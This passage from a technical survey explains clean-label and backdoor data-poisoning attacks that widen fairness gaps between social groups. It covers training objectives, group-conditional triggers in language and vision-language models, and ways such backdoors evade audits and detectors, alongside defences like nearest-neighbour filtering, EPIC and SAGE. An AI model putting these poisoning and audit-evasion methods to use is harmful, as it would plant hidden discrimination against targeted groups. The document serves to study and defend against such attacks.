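An attacker can exploit this by deciding which records the network sees at the end of the final epoch. Suppose a bank has 9,000 majority and 1,000 minority records, and 400 of the minority applicants repaid while 600 defaulted. The attacker wants the network to finish on data in which minority defaulters outnumber repayers by three to one:

1. The last 8,000 records contain all 600 minority defaulters but only 200 minority repayers, along with 7,200 majority records in their usual mix.
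2. The first 2,000 records contain the other 200 minority repayers and the remaining 1,800 majority records.

The network is trained on every record exactly once in the epoch. The minority makes up 10% of both parts, so the balance between groups looks normal throughout. But all the minority applicants in the early batches repaid, while only a quarter of those in the later batches did, and the later batches have more influence on the finished network.

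Ganesh and colleagues tested such orders on 50 fully trained networks, giving each one more epoch. They varied the ratio of high to low earners among the women's records at the end of the epoch, then did the same for men. This shifted accuracy between the groups, but overall accuracy changed little unless the ratio was extreme.

They then tested an adversarial order, which ends with one high-earning woman for every three low-earning women, against two methods of reducing bias. One method, reweighing, gives each combination of group and label a weight that depends on how common it is in the whole dataset. The other adds a penalty for unequal error rates to the training loss. The adversarial order widened the gap under both methods, as it did for an unprotected network.

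The penalty limited the damage better than reweighing because it responds to the network's current behaviour and gets stronger as the gap grows. Reweighing uses weights calculated from the whole dataset, which are wrong when the last part of the epoch has a different mix. It can also make an order meant to improve fairness overcorrect. Ending the epoch with equal numbers of high- and low-earning women made the unprotected network about as fair as one trained with a method for reducing bias, but with reweighing the same order put men at a disadvantage.

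Inspecting the training set cannot reveal this attack, because the full table of groups, features and labels is exactly what it should be and the corruption rate is zero. The theoretical guarantees for learners such as ERM don't help either, because they assume that the learned rule depends only on which records are in the set.

### What access the attacker needs

An attacker needs influence over data collection and a good supply of unusual genuine records to carry out adversarial sampling. The version that Chang and colleagues tested also requires access to the clean data and knowledge of the model's details. An employee who decides which past loans go into a training file might have all of this.

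To change the order, the attacker must control the sequence in which the training program reads the records, at least in the final epoch, and must know each record's group and label. The attacker could be an employee who runs the training, an outside company that does it for the bank, or someone who has tampered with the software that loads the data. Someone who only contributes records normally can't control their order, but may be able to choose when they appear if the program reads a file from top to bottom without shuffling, or keeps updating a model as new records arrive.

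The attack also depends on how the model learns. A regularised logistic regression trained until it reaches its single best fit will be the same whatever the order of the records. A network trained in batches generally doesn't converge to a single model, so the order can affect the result.

Shuffling the records before every epoch prevents the ordering attack, provided the attacker can't influence the shuffle. The gap then varies only as much as it would in any honest training run. This variation is still large enough for an insider to exploit by trying many random seeds, or choosing the epoch at which training stops, and keeping an unusually unfair network. Ganesh and colleagues found that the gap varied about as much between the epochs of one run as between separate runs. Shuffling also does nothing against adversarial sampling, because the chosen records are in the training set whatever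 their order.

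## Changing the inputs of one group imperceptibly

Sampling and ordering attacks use genuine records unaltered. An attacker who can edit photographs can also change one group's pictures so slightly that nobody notices, while leaving every label and group annotation correct.

### Small changes to pixels, large changes inside the network

An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns the picture into a list of numbers called its representation, and a final layer, which makes the decision from those numbers. Two pictures that look the same can have very different representations, because many small changes add up. Suppose one number in the representation is a weighted sum of 50,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 255, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising or lowering each value by 1 at random typically shifts the sum by about 2. An attacker who knows the weights can add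 1 to the values with positive weights and subtract 1 from the rest, which raises the sum by 500. Real networks have many layers, but an attacker can still calculate how each pixel affects the representation.

The frog attack by Shafahi and colleagues does this through feature collision. The attacker picks a target t, such as a picture of an aeroplane, and a base picture b, such as a frog, then looks for the picture x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖², where f(x) is the representation of x. The first term moves x towards the aeroplane in representation space, and the second keeps it looking like the frog, so an honest labeller will call it a frog. When the final layer is trained on the poisoned picture x with this label, its decision boundary turns so that x falls on the frog side, and the aeroplane usually ends up there too. In the experiment with dogs and fish, the boundary turned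 by 23 degrees on average. The method is much weaker if the developer retrains the whole network, because the early layers then adjust until the representation of x is back among the frogs and that of the aeroplane is not. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker knows the victim's model.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) developed gradient matching to attack networks trained from scratch. At each training step, the gradient of the loss determines the direction in which the network's weights move. If the attacker could add a picture of an aeroplane labelled "frog" to the training data, its gradient would push the network towards that mistake. The attacker instead alters correctly labelled frogs until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction, as measured by the cosine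 of the angle between the two gradients. The attack altered 1% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, by at most 16 out of 255 per pixel value. It succeeded 90% of the time against one network, compared with 1.25% for feature collision. On a standard benchmark that limited changes to 8 out of 255, it succeeded 45% of the time against the type of network the attacker had prepared for, but only 8% of the time against another type.

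Both methods usually target one picture at a time. Xu and colleagues found that gradient matching succeeded about 94% of the time on pictures whose predictions had fluctuated most during clean training. On pictures the model had classified most consistently, the success rate was as low as 47% for some target classes. An attacker who worked through a list of people from one group would therefore succeed on some and fail on others.

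### Moving one group's faces towards another's

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition*, attack a whole group at once. Suppose a program predicts from a photograph whether someone is smiling, and the attacker wants it to fail on smiling men. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker collects photographs of smiling men and of a reference group, such as smiling women.
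2. It alters the men's pixels, within a fixed limit, so that their representations move towards the women's.
3. While doing so, it keeps the model's prediction of "smiling" correct. Otherwise, some of the men might drift towards women who aren't smiling, which would not help the attack.
4. It adds the altered photographs to the training set with their true labels, along with an equal number of unaltered photographs of women.

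A human inspector would see that the training set has gained equal numbers of men and women, but nearly all the added examples lie near the women in representation space. Zeng and colleagues argue that this pulls the decision boundary towards the real smiling men, so the model starts to misclassify them.

The attacker minimises a distance between the groups plus λ times the model's loss on the correct label. A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the prediction correct. The two versions of the attack measure the distance differently.

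The group-wide version uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the two sets of representations as a whole. The similarity of two representations u and v is k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/γ), which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The distance is then

(average similarity among the men) + (average similarity among the women) − 2 × (average similarity between men and women).

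The women's photographs don't change, so the attacker can reduce this distance only by spreading the men's photographs out or moving them closer to the women's. No man's photograph has to resemble any particular woman's.

In the image-by-image version, the attacker first trains an extra classifier to predict gender from the same representations. The attacker then alters each man's photograph until the classifier's output is close to its output for a woman's photograph. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities, measures how close the two outputs are.

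Neither version needs the photographs that the finished model will be used on, because the attacker wants to affect everyone in the group, and the group's training photographs are a sample of what its other members look like. Feature collision does need the target picture, because it has to move poison next to that picture.

### The CelebA and FairFace experiments

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and on FairFace, which its creators balanced by race, gender and age. The protected attribute was gender. They used balanced subsets for training and testing, so the models were nearly fair before the attack. They then poisoned 5% of the training data. The table gives results for LightCNN-9, the first of three networks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on people who have the attribute the model predicts and on people who don't.

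| Prediction | Parity gap before | Group-wide attack | Image by image | Balanced accuracy before | Group-wide attack | Image by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Attractive" (CelebA) | 0.009 | 0.508 | 0.195 | 77.3% | 68.0% | 73.1% |
| Smiling (CelebA) | 0.018 | 0.155 | 0.067 | 92.0% | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| Age (CelebA) | 0.029 | 0.357 | – | 80.3% | 74.4% | – |
| Age (FairFace) | 0.065 | 0.332 | – | 74.2% | 72.3% | – |

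After the group-wide attack, the model labelled one gender "attractive" 51 percentage points more often than the other. The effect on smiling was much smaller. Zeng and colleagues chose these two tasks because attractiveness is subjective and hard to predict, while a smile is easy to recognise. The difference fits what Xu and colleagues found for single pictures, since predictions made with less confidence are easier to change. The gaps also depended on the type of network, and on VGG-19 they were only 29.3 percentage points for attractiveness and 6.2 for smiling.

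The table leaves out two image-by-image results for age because the paper gives the same gaps and accuracy for CelebA and FairFace, to four decimal places. At least one of these entries is probably a copying error. On ResNet-18, where the entries differ, the image-by-image attack worked slightly better for age than the group-wide one. It produced a gap of 0.474 compared with 0.427 on CelebA, and 0.312 compared with 0.289 on FairFace.

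The paper also gives two values for the equalised odds gap after the group-wide attack on attractiveness, 0.327 in its text and 1.016 in its table. The table is more likely to be right. A gap above 1 is possible only if the paper adds the two differences in error rates. That sum would be twice the parity gap if half of each gender in the test set had the label "attractive" and both differences had the same sign, and 1.016 is exactly twice the parity gap of 0.508. Nearly all the paper's other results for attacked models follow the same pattern. Under Chang and colleagues' definition, which takes the larger difference, the gap would be between 0.508 and 1.

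Older attacks hardly affected these models. Adversarial sampling, for example, raised the attractiveness gap to only 0.051, but these models had no equalised odds constraint for that attack to exploit.

The reason the new attack works so well is unclear. The original photographs of the attacked group stay in the training set, and the explanation about the decision boundary is an unproven intuition. The effect of adding more poison is also unclear. To test a defence called robust-fair training, Zeng and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned photographs. The attractiveness gap on LightCNN-9 then rose from 0.195 to 0.272 for the image-by-image attack but fell from 0.508 to 0.451 for the group-wide attack. The results have no error ranges, so this could be due to chance. There is also little other evidence to compare them with. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), a paper on backdoors,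 reviews fairness attacks and gives this one as its only example for face attributes.

### How well the attack hides and what it requires

The labels and group annotations are all correct, and the numbers of men and women stay balanced, so comparing tables of groups and labels, which exposed some of the swaps in the loan example, would find nothing. Inspecting the images might not help much either. According to *SAGE*, the professional labellers in the inspection study described earlier missed over 86% of the poison when attackers altered the images and left the labels alone.

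The attack is easier to detect in the finished model. In the attractiveness task, the group-wide attack lowered balanced accuracy by more than nine points, which an operator with clean test photographs would probably notice. In the smiling task, accuracy fell by less than three points, which an operator might dismiss as ordinary variation. In both tasks, comparing the model's predictions for men and women on clean photographs would reveal the gap.

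The conditions also favored the attacker, who knew the model's architecture, weights and training settings. The victim then retrained only the final classifier, on top of the same feature extractor the attacker had used to design the poison. Feature collision works best under these conditions too. If the victim retrained every layer, the extractor might learn to separate the altered men from the women again, as it did with the frogs.

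An attacker can realistically know the extractor in some systems, because many developers use public ones unchanged. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, exploited this in text-to-image generators. Developers often fine-tune these generators on people's choices between pairs of pictures. The attacker submits pairs in which the better-looking picture has the hidden features of some other concept, and annotators honestly prefer it. In one test, the attacker tried to make requests for an "attractive lady" produce women with black skin. With 2% of the data poisoned and pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255, the share of such images rose from about 2% to between 52% and 88%, depending on the image generator and training method.

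As a group, annotators looking for anything odd flagged only one of 120 altered pairs, although individual annotators flagged up to 7.5%. Duan and colleagues call this study small. Their attack changes how a program depicts people, so it doesn't show that the same method would widen a gap between groups in decisions about them.

### Poisoning fair representations

Some developers try to remove information about groups from the representation of the data. A bank could turn each customer's record into a representation that contains as little information as possible about the customer's sex, then use it for every decision, including decisions about future products. In *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) attack models that learn such representations.

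Let a be the customer's group and z the representation. The mutual information I(a, z) measures how much z reveals about a, and it is zero if z reveals nothing. A decision g(z) depends only on z, so it can't reveal more about the group than z does:

I(a, z) ≥ I(a, g(z)).

If I(a, z) is zero, every classifier that uses z satisfies demographic parity. The attacker therefore tries to make I(a, z) as large as possible, which removes this guarantee for all later decisions.

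Mutual information is hard to calculate for a neural network, so Liu and colleagues replace the objective in stages:

1. If some classifier can guess the group accurately from z, then z must contain information about the group. The loss of the best such classifier gives a lower bound on I(a, z).
2. Training this classifier again after every change to the poison would take too long. The attacker uses Fisher's linear discriminant score instead, which measures how far apart the two groups' representations are relative to their spread. If z is a single number with a variance of 0.5 in each group, the score is 1 when the group averages are 1 apart and 9 when they are 3 apart.
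3. The attacker uses gradient matching to alter training records so that learning from them raises this score.

The limit on changes differs from the one for images because these are tables of personal data. Each altered value must lie between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the clean data, and a penalty discourages large changes and changes to many features at once. The limit is loose enough that a low income could become a high one, and a column that records an occupation as 0 or 1 could end up holding 0.3. With the penalty used in the main experiments, the attack still altered between 89% and 97% of the features against two of the models. A stronger penalty reduced this to between 73% and 79%.

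Liu and colleagues call the attack clean-label because it changes neither the labels nor the group annotations. The attack fits NIST's definition of the term, but it fails the strictest of the three tests for clean-label data because the altered records aren't genuine. It may also fail the first test, since changing a person's features may make their old label wrong.

The attack was tested on four models that learn fair representations, using the Adult census data and a German credit dataset of 1,000 people. The attacker poisoned between 5% and 15% of the training data. The poisoned representations made it easier to predict a person's group, and demographic parity gaps grew substantially in most settings. Accuracy on the original task changed little. In most cases, the attack also outperformed versions of the attack by Mehrabi and colleagues that could flip labels or group annotations.

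A theorem in the paper estimates how much poison the attacker needs. When a model is already well trained, the gradients from clean records roughly cancel out, while those from poisoned records all push in the attacker's direction. If poison makes up a share α of the data, the average training step therefore contains a share α of the push that the attacker wants. The condition is

α ≥ c + (rC/2) · (1 + σ²/(bG²)),

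where r is the size of the training steps, b is the number of records in a batch, σ measures the noise in the gradients, G is the strength of the attacker's push, C limits how quickly the gradients can change and c is a small margin. Larger batches average out more noise, so the attacker needs less poison. Liu and colleagues describe this as the minimum share, but the proof shows only that this much is enough under their assumptions. A smaller share might also work.

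The experiments made the training run unusually predictable. The attacker had full knowledge of the model, which always started from the same random seed, and the training program didn't reshuffle the records between epochs. The five repetitions varied only in which records the attacker altered. The results are therefore strong evidence about attacks on a fixed, known training run, but weaker evidence about attacks by an outsider who contributes records to a run they can't predict.

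## Marks recognised at prediction time: triggers and subpopulations

The attacks described so far create a gap that anyone with clean test data can measure in the finished model. An attacker who can also mark inputs at prediction time can use a backdoor, which ties a trigger to an output they have chosen, to hide the harm until they want to cause it.

For example, an attacker might add a small coloured square to some training pictures and label them all "dog". The trained model still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but anything with the square as a dog. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* reports that simple backdoors had success rates between 97% and 100% on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothes, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

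### A trigger that affects only one group

An ordinary backdoor affects everyone the same way. An attacker could use one against a social group by adding the trigger only to that group's inputs, but would have to know who belongs to the group. In a group-conditional backdoor, everyone's input can contain the trigger, but the model changes its prediction only for the target group.

Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, write the training objective for such a backdoor as a sum of three parts. Let x be an input, a its correct answer, a* the answer the attacker wants, and τ(x) the same input with the trigger added. Training minimises the total of these average losses:

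1. **Clean inputs from everyone:** −log P(a | x). This keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs.
2. **Triggered inputs from other groups:** −log P(a | τ(x)). This teaches the model to ignore the trigger for these groups.
3. **Triggered inputs from the target group:** −log P(a* | τ(x)). This teaches the model to give the attacker's answer.

Each loss falls as the model gives the stated answer a higher probability, from about 2.3 at 10% to about 0.1 at 90%. An attacker who controls only some of the data can pursue the same objective by supplying records of the second and third kinds, since ordinary training minimises the loss on whatever records the training data contains.

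Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024), in *BadFair*, found that the second part is essential, even though the third already uses only the target group's inputs. They poisoned the data from which RoBERTa, a language model, learned to recognise toxic comments. The attacker wanted toxic comments about Jewish topics to pass as harmless whenever they contained certain trigger words.

When the attacker added the trigger only to comments about the target group, the model learned to respond to the trigger regardless of group. It called 97.6% of triggered comments about the target group harmless, and 97.4% of those about other groups. Adding triggered comments about other groups, with their true labels, cut the rate for other groups to 24.4%, but also cut the target group's rate to 79.5%. When Xue and colleagues used a substitute model to choose better trigger words, the target group's rate rose to 91.1% and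 the rate for other groups fell to 21.8%.

### How large the hidden gap can be

The BadFair attacker can alter training records but doesn't know the victim's model or control its training. Xue and colleagues tested the attack on three tasks with three language models, RoBERTa, XLNet and Llama-3-8B. The table gives the range across the models. Here the gap is the difference in accuracy between the target group and everyone else, not one of the three gaps in the background section.

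| Task and target group | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy without trigger, poisoned model | Gap without trigger | Gap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, Jewish topics | 89–92% | 88–91% | 2–3 points | 43–46 points |
| Sentiment of tweets, women | 87–91% | 86–89% | 2–4 points | 49–56 points |
| News topics, Asia | 90–91% | 87–90% | about 1 point | 77–79 points |

The gap is probably largest for news because that task has four classes, so most triggered articles are misclassified when the model labels them all "sports". Many of the comments that the trigger makes the model label "harmless" are harmless, so those predictions are still correct.

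In the main RoBERTa test, 15% of the comments contained the trigger. When 1% did, the gap on triggered comments was still 22.6 points. BadFair isn't clean-label, because the attacker relabels the target group's triggered records. The other groups' triggered records keep their true labels.

### A backdoor that survives further training

Developers often download a public model and keep training it on their own data, which tends to erase backdoors by overwriting what the model learned before. Luo and Shu designed a backdoor to survive this. Their attacker trains and publishes the model, so they have much more control than someone who only contributes data. During training, the attacker simulates later updates and shapes the model's internal representations so that the trigger shifts mainly those of the target group.

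The main test used LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, and HAM10000, a collection of skin images. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data. The trigger combined a pattern spread across the picture with added text, and was meant to make the model diagnose melanoma in women. The attacker labelled the triggered pictures of women as melanoma whatever their true label, so this attack isn't clean-label either.

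The victim then updated the model twice on clean pictures of other parts of the body. The table shows the results for LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The last column shows the results for a version of BadFair that Luo and Shu adapted to the same task.

| Stage | Accuracy without trigger | Gap without trigger | Gap with trigger | Gap with trigger, adapted BadFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
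| Release | 78.9% | 8.4 points | 49.2 points | 55.7 points |
| After first update | 93.6% | 0.7 points | 30.0 points | 9.5 points |
| After second update | 95.7% | 0.6 points | 30.9 points | 6.4 points |

After the second update, the model was right about 93% of the triggered pictures of men but only 62% of those of women.

The backdoor wasn't always this well hidden. On DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, a smaller model, the gap after two updates was about 70 points with the trigger and about 10 points without it. With LLaVA on chest X-rays, the gap was 14.4 points with the trigger and 5.2 without it, and the model was only 56% accurate on clean images. The attack also worked less well on skin images from a different patient population, where the average gap with the trigger never exceeded 12.4 points.

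The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. For LLaVA on HAM10000 after two updates, the main results show gaps of 28 to 33 points on triggered inputs, but a comparison with another update method shows gaps of 58 to 69 points. Both ranges are far above the gaps on clean inputs.

### Why a routine audit misses the gap

Suppose a bank tests its model on 1,000 majority and 1,000 minority applicants who would all repay. Without the trigger, the model approves 80% of each group. With the trigger, it still approves 80% of the majority but only 20% of the minority. The equal opportunity gap is therefore zero on ordinary applications and 60 points on triggered ones. If a share t of each group's applications contain the trigger, the audit measures an average gap of 60t points:

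| Applications with the trigger | Minority repayers approved | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 of 1,000 | 0 points |
| 1% | 794 of 1,000 | 0.6 points |
| 10% | 740 of 1,000 | 6 points |
| All | 200 of 1,000 | 60 points |

At 1%, the trigger causes about six people to be refused loans. The number of approvals in an untampered sample of this size often varies by 25 in either direction, so the audit can't detect an effect this small. A much larger sample could reveal it, but only if it included triggered applications. If the attacker adds the trigger only after the audit, the measured gap will be zero however many people the bank tests.

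Xue and colleagues ran an audit of this kind on a poisoned RoBERTa model that filters comments. On comments without the trigger, the model's demographic parity gap was 18.5 points, compared with 14.3 for a clean model, and its equal opportunity gap was 8.2 points, compared with 7.4. An auditor without the clean model for comparison would have found a moderately unfair filter and no sign of the much larger gap on comments with the trigger.

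The trigger is hard to find, but an auditor who knows it can easily find the gap by submitting each application twice, with and without the trigger. In the bank example, among 50 minority applicants who would repay, approvals would drop from about 40 to about 10.

### People who already carry the mark

An attacker can avoid triggers by targeting people who already share some combination of features, such as a certain trade and age. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced attacks that make a model fail on such a subgroup while leaving its other predictions mostly unchanged. The attacker adds records to a training set they have never seen, using other data from the same population as a guide. They select the subgroup by matching recorded features or by finding a cluster of similar cases in a neural network's representations.

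In one test on CIFAR-10, the collection of small pictures, adding 126 records gave the model a 74% error rate on the chosen subgroup. In a test on face photographs, adding 29 records raised the error on a subgroup by 50%. Jagielski and colleagues mainly used false labels, but the loan example with 60 swaps is a clean-label attack on a subpopulation because it targets high-scoring minority applicants and uses only genuine records.

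The harm affects every member of the subgroup on ordinary inputs, so an audit of that subgroup can reveal it. In their toxic comment test, Xue and colleagues also tried a subpopulation attack that flipped the target group's labels, with the same 15% poison. Accuracy on ordinary comments fell from 89.3% to 71.2%, and the gap between groups was 75.8 points, which an audit by group would easily detect.

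A narrower subgroup is harder to spot. If it contains 5% of a minority and its approval rate falls from 80% to 20%, the whole minority's rate falls by only three percentage points. The auditor would have to test the subgroup separately, without knowing which one the attacker chose. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) used 4,338 subgroups of the Adult census data, each defined by a combination of up to three features. An auditor who tested each one with a 5% risk of a false alarm would expect about 217 false alarms from a clean model.

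### What makes a subgroup easy to poison

Rose and colleagues measured how much poison an attacker needed to make a linear support vector machine misclassify at least half of a subgroup. Setting aside subgroups that needed no poison because the clean model already got them wrong left 2,736 subgroups from the Adult dataset. The amount needed varied widely, even between similar subgroups. Two subgroups of women in clerical jobs differed only in recorded relationship status, were similar in size, and had no errors under the clean model. One required poison equal to 2% of the clean data (roughly 310 records), and the other required 7% (roughly 1,100 records).

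The best predictor was the difference in loss on the clean data, L(h′) − L(h), where h is the clean model and h′ is the best model found that misclassifies at least half the subgroup. If the difference is small, a model can get the subgroup wrong without doing much worse on the rest of the data, so the clean records do little to prevent the attack.

In the loan example, the clean data contain 300 high-scoring minority applicants who repaid and 200 who defaulted. Approving them all causes 200 mistakes, 100 fewer than refusing them all. An attacker who can only add genuine records must therefore add 101 defaulters to make the learner refuse these applicants. If 450 of the 500 had repaid, the attacker would need to add 401.

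The size of a subgroup, the clean model's accuracy on it and the clean model's loss on it were all poor predictors of its vulnerability. The result for size seems to conflict with the earlier theory, in which smaller groups are more vulnerable, but halving a group in the loan example halves the poison needed only because the repayment rate stays the same and the learner decides each cell separately. A linear model uses the same weights for everyone, so to change its decisions about a small subgroup, the attacker may have to move a boundary that also depends on many other people's records.

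The experiments with Adult data also suggest a simpler warning sign, the share of people with the same features who have the opposite label. Among selected subgroups of similar size, those with a higher share were usually easier to poison. But this sign is unreliable, since subgroups with similar shares needed very different amounts of poison.

These results are for linear models and for attackers who could choose both features and labels. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 label-flipping experiments on neural networks, using image and text data, and found that larger models were more vulnerable. They argue that large models can memorise rare cases and so treat each subgroup more independently.

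Gupta and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the learner gives everyone in a subgroup the most common label among that subgroup's training records. They prove that an attacker who flips enough of those labels controls the prediction for the whole subgroup and changes nothing outside it. Jagielski and colleagues also argue that such learners can't defend against this attack. The learner in the loan example has this weakness unless it pools the two groups.

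### Are clean-label backdoors weaker?

In a label-changing backdoor, only the trigger explains why a picture of a cat has the label "dog", so the model has to learn the trigger to fit the data. A clean-label attacker adds the trigger to pictures of dogs, which the model can recognise without it. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, say this is why researchers generally believe clean-label backdoors are harder to plant. *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on defences, also describes them as less successful.

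Measurements of older attacks support this. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that two standard clean-label attacks succeeded 48.18% and 1.78% of the time when the attacker poisoned 10% of the target class. By contrast, *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports success rates of about 69% and 73% for two label-changing attacks that poisoned only 0.05% of the whole training set.

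However, newer attacks show that a backdoor can be effective even when the labels are correct. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 20 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 (0.04%). Their attack succeeded 95.7% of the time and didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Seven earlier clean-label attacks with the same limit on pixel changes succeeded at most 10.2% of the time, and four of them succeeded less than 1% of the time. The new attack was less effective on two transformer networks, where it succeeded 50% and 36% of the time.

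The attack also needed far more poison on a set of larger, more detailed pictures. To reach 84%, the attacker had to poison 520 pictures, which made up only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. A clean-label attacker can use only records that already have the label it wants, so a small share of the whole dataset may be a large share of the records it can use.

The evidence therefore suggests that many, but not all, clean-label backdoors fail at poisoning rates where label-changing ones work. The best recent clean-label attack does at least as well as the label-changing attacks above, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different settings. These results also provide little evidence about gaps between groups, because the clean-label attacks tested weren't designed to affect one social group and spare another, while BadFair and Luo and Shu's attack both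 relied on false labels.

### Detecting a backdoor in a finished model

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can search for one, commonly by looking for a pattern that pushes inputs from many classes into a single class. Xue and colleagues tried two such detectors on 50 clean and 50 poisoned models. The detectors classified 94% to 99% of the models correctly when the poisoned ones contained ordinary backdoors, but only 54% and 58% when they contained BadFair, little better than guessing. The detectors searched across all groups together, while BadFair's trigger mainly affects one group.

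Searching for triggers separately within each group raised one detector's accuracy to 70%, but the test used only 20 models. Guessing at random would get at least 14 of them right about 6% of the time. The auditor also has to know which groups to search and have group annotations for the test inputs.

Other detectors look for side effects of the backdoor. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning makes a model that describes pictures more likely to mention the attacker's chosen word, even without the trigger. The detector adds noise to 100 clean pictures to weaken the visual evidence, then checks whether the same word keeps appearing in the descriptions when it doesn't match the pictures. Its accuracy was between 87.5% and 97.9% across three models and six kinds of backdoor.

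All six backdoors used false labels and replaced one object with another, such as a person with a dog. Guo and colleagues expect clean-label backdoors to leave a weaker signal and suggest watching for unusual behaviour while the model is in use. It is an open question whether their detection method would detect a trigger that works on only one social group.

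## Defences against clean-label poisoning

Looking for wrong labels is the simplest way to clean a training set. It can expose a backdoor that relies on false labels, but it finds nothing when every label is correct. Guo and colleagues note that methods that look for inconsistent labels or an unusual distribution of labels work less well against clean-label poison. A second round of labelling doesn't help either, because another honest labeller will also label the altered frog image as a frog.

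Summary statistics are of little use against attacks on a single target, which leave no trace in the data as a whole. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that defenders identify the examples that are easiest to poison and protect those first. Simple outlier filters often fail too. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) attributes this to attackers placing clean-label poison on or near the region where genuine data lie.

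Defenders can also look for subtler signs of tampering and remove suspicious records, train the model so that each record has less influence on it, or prove a limit on the damage a given amount of poison can do. Researchers have tested most of these methods on altered pictures, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks that use only genuine records.

### Nearest-neighbour filtering

An altered frog has the right label for what it shows but the wrong label for its place in representation space, where it lies among aeroplanes. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, use this to find it:

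1. Run every training picture through a network to get its representation.
2. Find the k other pictures whose representations are closest to it.
3. Remove the picture if its own label isn't the most common one among these neighbours.

The number k should be more than twice the number of poisoned pictures. Suppose 50 altered frogs lie close to one aeroplane. If k is 20, all of an altered frog's neighbours may be other altered frogs, in which case the filter keeps it. If k is 101, at most 49 of the neighbours are altered frogs, so the genuine aeroplanes outvote them.

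With k = 5,000, the filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons from CIFAR-10 and only 0.6% of the clean images. A filter that removed the images farthest from the centre of their class caught 395 of the poisons. The test favoured the defence because the representations came from a network trained only on clean data.

The filter did less well in later tests. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that gradient matching succeeded 21% of the time with the filter and 25% without it. *SAGE* (October 2026) reported that the filter found an average of between 19 and 219 of 500 poisons, depending on the attack.

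The method also assumes that similar cases nearly always have the same label. In the loan example, 40% of high scorers default. A filter that compared applicants by score would remove every high scorer who defaulted, whether or not an attacker had planted the record.

### EPIC: removing isolated examples during training

Yang and colleagues noticed that not every poisoned picture contributes to an attack. They studied poisons from gradient matching and from bullseye polytope, a refinement of feature collision that surrounds the target's representation with poisons, and searched for the smallest subset that still made the attack work. The attack needed only 8% of the poisons when they trained a network from scratch, but about 90% when they retrained only the last layer.

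One explanation is that an attacker who can change pixels only slightly can't make every picture match the target's gradient. The few pictures that do match it drift away from their own class during training. Because they start from different pictures, they also take different paths and become isolated from each other.

EPIC, short for Effective Poison Identification, removes such isolated pictures. It first trains the network normally for 10 to 30 epochs, then repeats these steps every few epochs:

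1. Calculate the gradient that each picture produces in the last layer.
2. In each class, choose a set of central pictures so that every picture has a similar one in the set. Between 10% and 30% of the data are chosen.
3. Assign every picture to the most similar central picture.
4. Remove any central picture to which no other picture was assigned.

In the original tests, the mildest version cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 2.3% and lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 92.5%. It also increased training time from 1 hour 18 minutes to 1 hour 50 minutes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 pictures in 200 classes, a stronger version cut the success rate of bullseye polytope from 40% to 0%.

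*SAGE* could not reproduce the Tiny ImageNet result. Bullseye polytope succeeded 30% of the time both with and without EPIC. On CIFAR-10, EPIC stopped most gradient-matching attacks, but it removed about 20,000 of the 50,000 pictures, including fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons. Removing that many pictures at random would have caught about 200. This fits the original explanation that ineffective poisons form large clusters, which EPIC keeps, but it makes EPIC a poor way to identify poisons.

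An attacker who knows about EPIC could try to make the effective poisons cluster together. Yang and colleagues expect this to be difficult but did not test it.

### SAGE: starting from a few verified examples

Many other defences compare the training data with a trusted set of 100 to 10,000 clean examples. Such a set is hard to build when inspectors miss most altered pictures. In tests of five of these defences, performance collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned.

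*SAGE* needs far fewer examples because it uses verified poisons as well as verified clean pictures. The standard version for CIFAR-10 starts with two clean pictures from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones, 22 in total. *SAGE* also needs a network that gives similar pictures similar representations. The researchers trained this network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to predict each picture's label from the labels of the most similar pictures in a reference set.

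The defender then gives each unverified picture a score:

score = Σ exp(τ·sⱼ) over the verified poisons / Σ exp(τ·sⱼ) over all verified pictures.

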